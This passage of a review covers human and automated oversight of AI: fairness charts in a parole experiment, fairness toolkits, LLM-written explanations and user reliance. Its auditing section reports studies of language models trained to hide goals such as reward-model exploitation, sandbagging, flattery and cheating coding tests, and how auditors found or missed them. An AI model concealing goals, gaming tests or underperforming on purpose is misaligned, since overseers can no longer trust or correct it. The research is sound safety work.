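An alternative is to show people the bias itself. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that this made parole decisions fairer. They recruited 48 Americans through a crowdworking site, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants did not need any experience of parole work.

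Each participant decided whether to release people described in short profiles. The researchers built the profiles from real criminal records, then altered them so that Black and white people, and men and women, had equivalent histories. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of these three stages varied between participants.

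The chart was meant to show a gap in accuracy between groups. If 70% of the white people whom an AI would keep in prison went on to reoffend, compared with 55% of the Black people, the gap would be 15 points. The chart also divided the gap among the AI's inputs. To calculate an input's share, a program would shuffle its values between people and measure how much the gap shrank. If shuffling the number of earlier crimes cut the gap to 5 points, that input would account for 10 of the 15 points.

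The experiment used no such model. The researchers made the AI's recommendations right exactly half the time and drew the charts from random numbers, so that half showed high bias and half low. This gave them close control, but the charts contained no information about which recommendations were wrong or unfair, so even a participant who understood every chart perfectly couldn't have used them to catch a biased recommendation.

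Daish and colleagues nevertheless found that unfairness fell sharply. They measured bias as the size of the difference between each participant's accuracy for Black people and for white people, and did the same for men and women.

| Average gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Alone, 8 decisions | AI, 16 decisions | AI and chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white people | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
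| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected from an unbiased person, by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The last row, a simple calculation added here for comparison, suggests that the improvement came from the number of decisions. Someone who ignores race and is right 60% of the time will still do better with one group than the other by luck. The average gap is about 27 points with four people in each group and about 14 with 16, just as the share of heads varies more in four coin tosses than in 16. The measured gaps are no larger than this at any stage. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers would not significantly affect their results, but this is hard to reconcile with the size of the chance gaps.

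Other results support the same conclusion. The charts showed only racial bias, yet the gap between men and women fell by about as much. People agreed with the AI 59% of the time without charts and 57% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The researchers do report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with charts. The 45% is odd because half of the people in the profiles had reoffended, so participants who were right 60% of the time should have been right in more than half of their denials. The calculation may have given a zero to participants who denied parole to nobody in a group, which would happen more often with only eight decisions.

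Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they found the system harder to use with charts. The study does not show whether people would make fairer decisions if they knew how biased a model was. A better test with the same data would compare the 16 decisions made with high-bias charts to the 16 made with low-bias charts. If people used the charts, they should have rejected the AI's advice more often when the chart showed high bias.

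### Reasons for one decision and a record of many

An explanation of a prediction describes what influenced the model's output in one case. A measurement of bias compares errors or outcomes across many people, and it doesn't require knowing how the model works. The two can lead to different conclusions. In the biography experiment, the job-related highlights suggested that the model was sound, but counting its mistakes on those 14 biographies would have shown that it mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the three men.

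Readers would have learned more from that count than from the highlights. They would have seen that three of the six women labelled teachers were really professors, so those six biographies deserved a second look. They would still have had to work out which three from the text. Relabelling all six as professors would have corrected three mistakes and made three new ones. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers this kind of information about groups directly, but they didn't test the idea.

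Telling people that a model is biased may not be enough to stop them from following it. The Joint Research Centre plainly told one group of participants that their model would lead them to discriminate, and they followed it as often as the other group followed a fair model. They didn't learn how large the bias was or which choices it had affected, so more specific information might have worked better.

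Staff also can't see a pattern of discrimination in their own decisions. A researcher needs about 800 independent choices to tell a 55% preference for one group from an even split, and each participant in the Centre's experiment made 12. The Centre could measure discrimination because it had almost 17,000 choices. A large bank or employer could likewise analyse the final decisions of all its staff together, which would reveal both bias from the model and bias that staff added by overriding it.

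## Developers and auditors using interpretability and fairness tools

Developers and auditors can run a model on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, so they can look for patterns of discrimination that one employee couldn't see in a dozen decisions. Their tools include charts of what a model has learned, toolkits that compare its errors between groups, and methods for reading a language model's internal activity. Researchers can test such tools by planting a fault and counting how many people find it. In one such test, data scientists missed most of the faults. In later tests, interpretability tools helped auditors with some language models and hindered them with others.

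### Faults hidden in census data

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what problems they met in their daily work. They then built versions of six common problems into a task in which a model uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Eleven people with machine-learning experience examined the model. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a developer can draw each one as a curve.

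The missing ages show how a fault in the data affects a chart. Developers often fill a gap with the average value, and the researchers imitated this by setting the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. Suppose the data contained 100 people aged 38, of whom 30 were high earners, and the researchers then changed the age of another 100 high earners to 38. The share of high earners at that age would rise from 30% to 65%, and the model would predict a jump in income at exactly 38. This is why the chart for age has a spike there.

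| Problem | How it appeared in the task | People who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate kinds of job | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education entered twice, under two names | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
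| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Participants hardly needed a chart to notice the last two problems, since an experienced data scientist could doubt a 1994 model without one. They found the four faults hidden in the data 11 times out of a possible 44. The test was also lenient, because the questions pointed to the affected inputs and any sign of confusion or suspicion in an answer counted as finding the fault.

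The participants nonetheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the spike and accepted it, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two, however, had expected the charts to explain more and largely gave up on them.

Everyone had a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped people find faults or distracted them from the data.

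### Charts with the labels swapped

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least influential inputs appeared to be the most important. These charts were similar to the placebo explanations in the fraud experiment.

People who saw the swapped labels were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly less willing to call it ready for use, and they were no more likely to mention a suspicion about the data or the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Many cited their general experience or the mere existence of the charts as reasons for their rating.

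When asked what the score axis meant on the chart for a single prediction, 5.6% of respondents described it accurately, 55% misunderstood it entirely, and the rest gave an incomplete answer or repeated the axis title. Respondents read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. Those with more machine-learning experience were more reluctant to release the model, though this finding comes from an unplanned analysis. Unlike at work, respondents also couldn't explore the data themselves.

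Better instruction might help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners were able to use a different tool to answer questions about a model, though they struggled with background concepts. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced people. But Kaur's participants also had a printed tutorial, so the quality of the tutorial presumably matters. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that the same overtrust and misreading persisted in work published between 2023 and 2025.

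### What a fairness toolkit computes

A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures differences in how a model treats groups of people and offers algorithms for reducing them. IBM's AIF360 has more than 71 measures and nine such algorithms. Some of the algorithms change the training data, some the training process, and others the finished model's outputs. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, also includes guides on when to use which measure.

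Whether a model is judged fair can depend on the measure used. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 800 of the men and 500 of the women would repay. The model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their gender. It therefore approves 720 + 40 = 760 men and 450 + 100 = 550 women. This model would pass a fairness test that compares error rates but fail one that compares approval rates.

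| Measure | Men | Women | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 76% | 55% | The model favours men |
| Good payers approved | 90% | 90% | The model treats both equally |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 95% | 82% | The model is more lenient with women |

Toolkits call the first row's comparison disparate impact and the second's equal opportunity. No adjustment can satisfy both here without changing how well the model predicts for one group. If the bank lowered the cut-off for women until approval rates matched, women who were good payers would be more likely to get a loan than men who were good payers. The software can compute every row, but someone has to decide which difference would be unjust in this case.

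Deng, Balayn and colleagues report that many practitioners who want to use toolkits don't understand how fairness measures differ. They describe a 2023 study in which many participants ran every measure available and used the results to argue that a model was fair. Developers have more than 71 measures to choose from, so they can probably find one that makes a model look fair.

### Where developers get stuck

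Many teams can't fill in such a table because they don't know their users' demographics. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams and surveyed 267. Most auditing methods need each person's gender or ethnicity, but teams often had this information only for a region or an organisation, if at all. A school software company, for example, might know the make-up of a school but not that only its gifted or remedial pupils used the product. One hiring team built a model to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it because it was unreliable. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 70% said that tools that worked without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

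Other needs arose earlier in development, before the stage at which the toolkits are used. Among teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, whereas fairness research had mostly treated the data as fixed. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students. These were rare in the team's data, and finding more seemed to require scoring every essay first.

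In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners build a model to decide which Portuguese school students needed tutoring, then try Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time while thinking aloud. Seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring inputs such as sex, and none of the seven considered whether other inputs might act as proxies for those inputs. The Joint Research Centre built its "fair" hiring and lending models in much the same way.

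The toolkits also led some participants to change the problem they were solving. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. A yes-or-no prediction gives less information about which students need the most help. Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular measure or sensitive input. Participants had only about half an hour with the two toolkits, which encourages shortcuts, but several said they would work the same way in their jobs.

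### What makes a team adopt a toolkit

Ten of the eleven said a toolkit would have to fit into their existing work. Eight liked that Fairlearn's commands resembled those of scikit-learn, a library they already used to build models. Others wanted charts they could show to managers. In an accompanying survey, 22 of 24 people said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for such testing.

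People also had reasons to abandon a toolkit. Some worked on recommendation systems or numerical predictions, which the toolkits handled poorly. Some couldn't explain the measures to colleagues in business roles. Employers also gave them little reason to persist. In Holstein's survey, 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and only 21% said their team prioritised it a lot or a great deal.

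Whether a team adopts a fairness toolkit doesn't depend much on how well it detects unfairness. A team could adopt one because it is convenient and its output looks good in presentations, or drop an accurate one because nobody has time to learn it.

### More use and more paperwork

According to the 2026 review, practice has changed a good deal. Since 2023, studies have more often found teams routinely using fairness toolkits and adapting SHAP and LIME to their own needs. Teams also write more documentation, such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model's uses, performance and limits. Documentation now counts towards some staff's performance targets.

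Practitioners' familiarity with toolkits may have grown less than the review suggests, because the 2022 toolkit study it cites as evidence of earlier unfamiliarity recruited only people who had never used one. There is better evidence of a change in attitudes. A researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue.

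Old difficulties also persist in high-risk uses. The review found that organisations in finance, personnel and healthcare often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it. Practitioners elsewhere worried that documentation would become a compliance exercise, and found it hard to keep up to date as models changed. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports that practices ranged from no formal method to proper measures, and that only three participants described explicit fairness metrics.

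There is much less evidence on whether these tools make models fairer. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) examines American financial services, which has some of the oldest testing programmes, but it also relies on interviews, with 35 people. Interviews can show why people don't use a toolkit, but those who do use one may not know what problems they have missed.

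Tests of compliance tools have a similar weakness. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) reports trials of a toolkit for the EU AI Act with groups that included a small company's three executives and 54 practitioners on a master's programme. The developers asked how easy the toolkit was to navigate and understand, and how well it supported continuing compliance work. They could instead have given people the file of an imaginary high-risk system with, say, five unmet legal duties, and counted how many each person found with and without the toolkit. Kaur's participants felt they understood the charts, so they would have given good ratings in a satisfaction survey, but they found only a quarter of the faults in the data.

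### Searching a language model for a hidden goal

Researchers have planted faults most systematically in language models, to test ways of auditing them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal then looked for it. Three could study the model's internal activity and its training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, prompted the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and didn't find the goal.

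The interpretability tools may not explain the successful teams' results, because those teams also had the training data and only one team had neither. Human contests of this kind are hard to repeat, since a team that knows the answer can't take part again. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, gives no detection rates. The study had one team of auditors and ten models.

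*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering the user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

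| What the agent had | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus answers from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus unusual ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

The unusual prompts included having the model write the user's next message and giving it the first words of its own answer. They helped only when a second model tried many versions. In two-thirds of the audits where one of these methods was available, the agent never used it on its own.

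Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and were trained less strongly against confessing. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Steering a model towards honesty did the most harm, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

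A tool could fail to help even when it found the right evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming and its input formats, but the auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The same tool did help with a behaviour that involved scepticism about AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16. With two of the prompting methods, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16.

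Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to use tools better. But a second comparison suggests that the auditor's skill isn't the only limit. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to follow simple decision trees and gave every auditing method the same budget of questions and answers. When a model explained itself truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. Those tools helped only if they identified the features that drove the decision.

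### Counting false alarms

AuditBench's scoring didn't penalise the agent for making nine wrong guesses out of ten, but a developer would have to investigate all ten. Liu and Yang (2026) counted false alarms as well as flaws found in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a large trial, and made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some treated a known danger sign as protective, and others had an abrupt jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions for patients it made up.

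It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports the researchers could check failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but very small in the model. About 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing the researchers could find. On average, it listed 17 problems for models without a planted flaw and 10 for models with one.

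A hospital wouldn't know whether its model had a planted flaw. If it had investigated only the first problem listed in each report, it would have caught almost every planted flaw, but it would also have had a problem to investigate in 21 of the 24 audits of unaltered models. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it.

They also wrote a conventional script, which found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script because they designed it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model also had a hint, since its instructions named the three kinds of problem. The flaws were large enough that a planted underestimate turns a 50% risk of death into 27%. The language model missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed danger signs.

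### Faults that nobody planted

Natural faults may be smaller than planted ones and may also leave different traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary language models and found its causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, apparently because the original names had misled the model.

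The researchers then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The agent worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. All three tools had helped in earlier contests with planted behaviours, but none improved the agent's predictions here. This held for both models studied and for agents from three companies.

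Karvonen and colleagues think this is because training a model to have a secret leaves concepts in its internal activity that are unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural error is usually something already in the prompt, like the word "max". The tools' outputs typically mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

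The two kinds of study also set different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. In AuditBench the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas here it was given the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause. A tool might be good at suggesting where to look but poor at establishing a cause. Anyone who can run the model could also make the edit and observe the result, as the researchers did to get their answers. The tools would matter most where no such check exists, for example in determining whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

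A more realistic test of auditing tools would use real faults that were discovered only after release. Researchers could give auditors the Allegheny screening tool as it stood before the county discovered its faulty database queries, or the sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals installed. They could then compare auditors who had a particular auditing tool with those who didn't. If the auditor were an AI, the researchers would have to choose faults that weren't described in its training data.

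## People reading explanations written by language models

People who use a language model at work usually have only its answer and a paragraph of reasons, while an auditor can test the model's account of itself by editing the prompt and running the model again. In several experiments, such reasons led people to follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The main exception is an experiment with logic questions, in which written reasons also helped people reject wrong answers.

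### Reasons that make a case for an answer

A feature attribution gives a loan officer a list of inputs to interpret. A written explanation turns those inputs into an argument, usually for a single answer. It may read like a competent colleague's reasoning even if the model reached its answer in some other way. A fluent explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful or useful. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's plausibility to a reader from its faithfulness to the model's computation and its utility, meaning whether it helps the reader achieve a goal.

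For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took the right and the wrong answer to 12 trivia questions and asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting every one, including the wrong answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Nobody could do this with SHAP, because SHAP values have to add up to the output the model actually gave. A language model can also misreport figures in its prompt, as happened at the Singapore bank OCBC when models turned SHAP values into prose.

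### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues had 308 American adults each answer eight of these questions with the help of an imaginary chatbot that was right half the time. Some of the chatbot's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy when the chatbot was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

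| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

On average, explanations led people to follow about 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 7 points more of the wrong ones, so accuracy rose by only one point. Sources raised accuracy by 6 points, mostly because people followed fewer wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often seemed more believable than the right ones. People may follow wrong answers less often on ordinary questions.

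Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases that had them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, which could explain some of the gap. Even people who opened a source usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate.

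Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for South America. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and about 73% of those with none. A contradiction roughly cancelled the effect of an explanation. But the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and people may have found those three questions easier. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often than the 2024 version of ChatGPT did, which would give readers fewer such clues.

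*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found the same general pattern as earlier work. Written explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

### The persuasion paradox and its revision

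In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 science and engineering students ten visual puzzles each. In each puzzle, students chose the shape that completes a three-by-three grid. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's reasons found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The paradox, according to the researchers, is that fluent explanations made people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate.

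The paper was revised on 18 August 2026, according to *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026). The new version has a new title, beginning *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, and no longer claims a persuasion paradox. It still gives the 16.2% and 37.5% figures, but reports that the differences across the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055).

The first version had reported a highly significant difference (p < .001) in a test of six groups. These apparently included the people who worked alone and a "selective automation" group with no participants of its own. The researchers had created that group by taking the answers of people who saw probabilities and replacing them with the AI's answer wherever the AI clearly favoured one option. The first version also reported the same test result for errors caught as for overall accuracy, so one of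 the two was probably a mistake.

A p-value of .055 doesn't show that the groups were equally good at catching errors. But the design raises more serious doubts about the two figures than the p-value does:

- Each group had 80 chances to catch an error (20 people and four wrong answers each). The percentages therefore stand for 13 errors caught and 30.
- They are the lowest and highest results of the four groups, and the extremes of several small groups will usually look far apart.
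- The groups saw different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers that came with written reasons, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle.
- The researchers also chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each group, so that each AI would be right on six. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of adding written reasons to the AI's answer, because both groups saw something besides the answer. People who saw only the answer were right 53.5% of the time overall, compared with 57.0% for those with written reasons and 60.5% for those with probabilities. The two headline figures are a reason to run a larger experiment, but a designer can't use them to estimate how many errors people would miss because of written reasons.

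A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of different puzzles by having 27 master's students answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

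Explanations therefore made these students more confident without making them more accurate, as the first version claimed. But the explanations did not appear to stop them from catching errors. In the cases analysed where the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. They had already settled on an answer before they saw the explanation, so one shown together with the AI's answer might have influenced them more.

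### Logic questions where written reasons helped

Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of them correctly.

| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
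| Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the AI's explanations also outperformed the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so this is a rare case of complementarity. The comparison is fairer than the one with visual puzzles because the AI was the same for every group. However, the groups were just as small, and the evidence that people were more accurate overall is stronger than the evidence that they caught more errors. Probabilities helped little, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

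The two experiments also used different kinds of explanations, which could matter. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the answer it chose. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options, so a student could compare the explanation of its preferred answer with those of the others.

An experiment with LSAT questions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) suggests that this comparison was important. Explaining only the AI's top answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Explanations that adapted to the situation, sometimes covering the top two answers, seemed more promising in those cases. Language models have improved a lot since 2020, so better explanations could also account for the different results.

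### Evidence in the same window

If people rarely follow links, a designer could put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowd workers. Each participant saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and said how certain it was, as a percentage. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

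One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third group got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
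| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. Participants said they had based their decision on the documents in 67.8% of cases, more often than on anything else. Those given written reasons opened fewer documents, presumably because the reasons summarised the documents. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

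Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped people assess the AI critically. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. Participants could also avoid every wrong verdict, without penalty, by always choosing more research. In an early trial, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, but they changed the question because people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI.

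The stated certainty affected how often people used the verdicts. They used 63% of them when it was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that confident verdicts were right no more often than doubtful ones, so using doubtful verdicts less often couldn't improve anyone's decisions. In real use, a stated probability helps only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

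Participants also wanted to know where the documents came from, which the researchers had hidden. Some treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was credible. An earlier question-answering study with 136 people, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), likewise found that people trusted extracts from a text more than explanations written by ChatGPT. It also found that satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the AI were negatively correlated with performance.

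### Wrong rejections of innovation proposals

Evaluators of new ideas often have no document that could settle whether an idea is good. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported that an AI's written reasons led experienced evaluators to follow its advice to reject promising proposals. The primary paper is *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), by Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and six colleagues, earlier titled *The Narrative AI Advantage?*.

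The experiment used 48 real submissions to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 228 evaluators were 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners. They made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject a submission, without AI, with an AI's recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

In the paper's conference abstract, Lane and colleagues report that people did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the AI gave reasons, and that adding reasons made people follow the AI more often without improving their decisions. In the later version that Wright quotes, however, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators followed too many of the AI's rejections.

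Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research, reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time in both groups that saw its advice, and 54% of the time in the group that didn't. If these figures are right, giving reasons barely changed how often people agreed with the AI overall. The reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed. They made people more willing to reject submissions, so fewer weak ones passed.

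A rejection counted as wrong if a panel of four experts thought the submission should go forward. The panel may have misjudged some submissions, and the experiment can't show which ideas would have succeeded. Still, the written reasons moved evaluators further from the panel's view of which ideas deserved further consideration.

### Whether cheap checking explains the results

One hypothesis is that written reasons help readers when they are easy to check and mislead them otherwise. For example, a loan officer can check "her debts take up 30% of her income" against the file in seconds, but he may accept "her profile suggests limited resilience to financial shocks" because it sounds right, even though he can't easily check it.

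The results fit this hypothesis only in part. In the innovation experiment, where checking was difficult, reasons led evaluators to follow too many wrong rejections. Explanations also led trivia players without sources to follow more wrong answers, but they followed more right ones too, and their overall accuracy rose slightly. When checking was easy, reasons helped with the LSAT questions in 2026 and made no clear difference in the fact-checking experiment. In the 2020 LSAT experiment, explanations of the AI's top answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong and raised it when the AI was right. The visual puzzles are harder to classify because the whole puzzle was on the screen, but readers had to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture.

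The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because it varied explanations and sources separately. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points without sources and by 8.7 points with them. If the hypothesis were right, the increase should have been smaller with sources. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that sources made explanations safer. One reason may be that most people didn't click on the sources. Following a link takes some effort, and an explanation may make it seem unnecessary.

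The evidence better supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, that easy checking may limit the harm, but whether reasons help also depends on what they contain. Reasons that cover several options can help readers notice that the AI has chosen badly. None of these experiments kept the written reasons the same and varied only how hard they were to check, though researchers have done similar tests with other kinds of explanation.

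### How close these tasks are to high-risk work

The trivia, visual puzzles and LSAT questions are very different from high-risk work. Each has a definite answer, a mistake harms nobody else, and the participants were students or crowd workers. The LSAT questions also include all the information needed to answer them, while a recruiter or a doctor often has to decide without important facts.

Fact-checking is somewhat closer, because a benefits officer who compares an AI's summary with an applicant's file has a similar task, although the file may run to hundreds of pages instead of two short documents. The innovation experiment resembles the early stages of recruitment, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. In both, people screen many real applications quickly, there is no certain answer, and a good applicant they reject may never come to their attention again.

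Only one of these studies involved a medical task. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners each diagnose 40 simulated patients with lung disease, using a chatbot that gave more wrong suggestions in some sessions than in others. The chatbot explained its suggestions with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, although doctors trusted highlighted text most, found decision trees least demanding and took longest with flowcharts.

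The doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable chatbot and 95.5% of the time with the less reliable one. They made about 11 mistakes with the first and 20 with the second, spread over four formats, which is too few to show whether one format helped doctors catch more errors than another. Every doctor had an explanation for every case, so a hospital couldn't use the results to decide whether to show explanations at all.

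## Users approving the actions of AI agents

Unlike a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to act on, an AI agent edits files, runs programs or fills in web forms itself. The person supervising it has to stop a bad step before the agent takes it, or repair the damage afterwards. In experiments published in 2026, people often approved harmful steps, and at least one large developer now leaves most of the checking to software. Most of the evidence comes from programming, so it may not apply to agents that handle loan files or patient records.

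### One request, from proposal to approval

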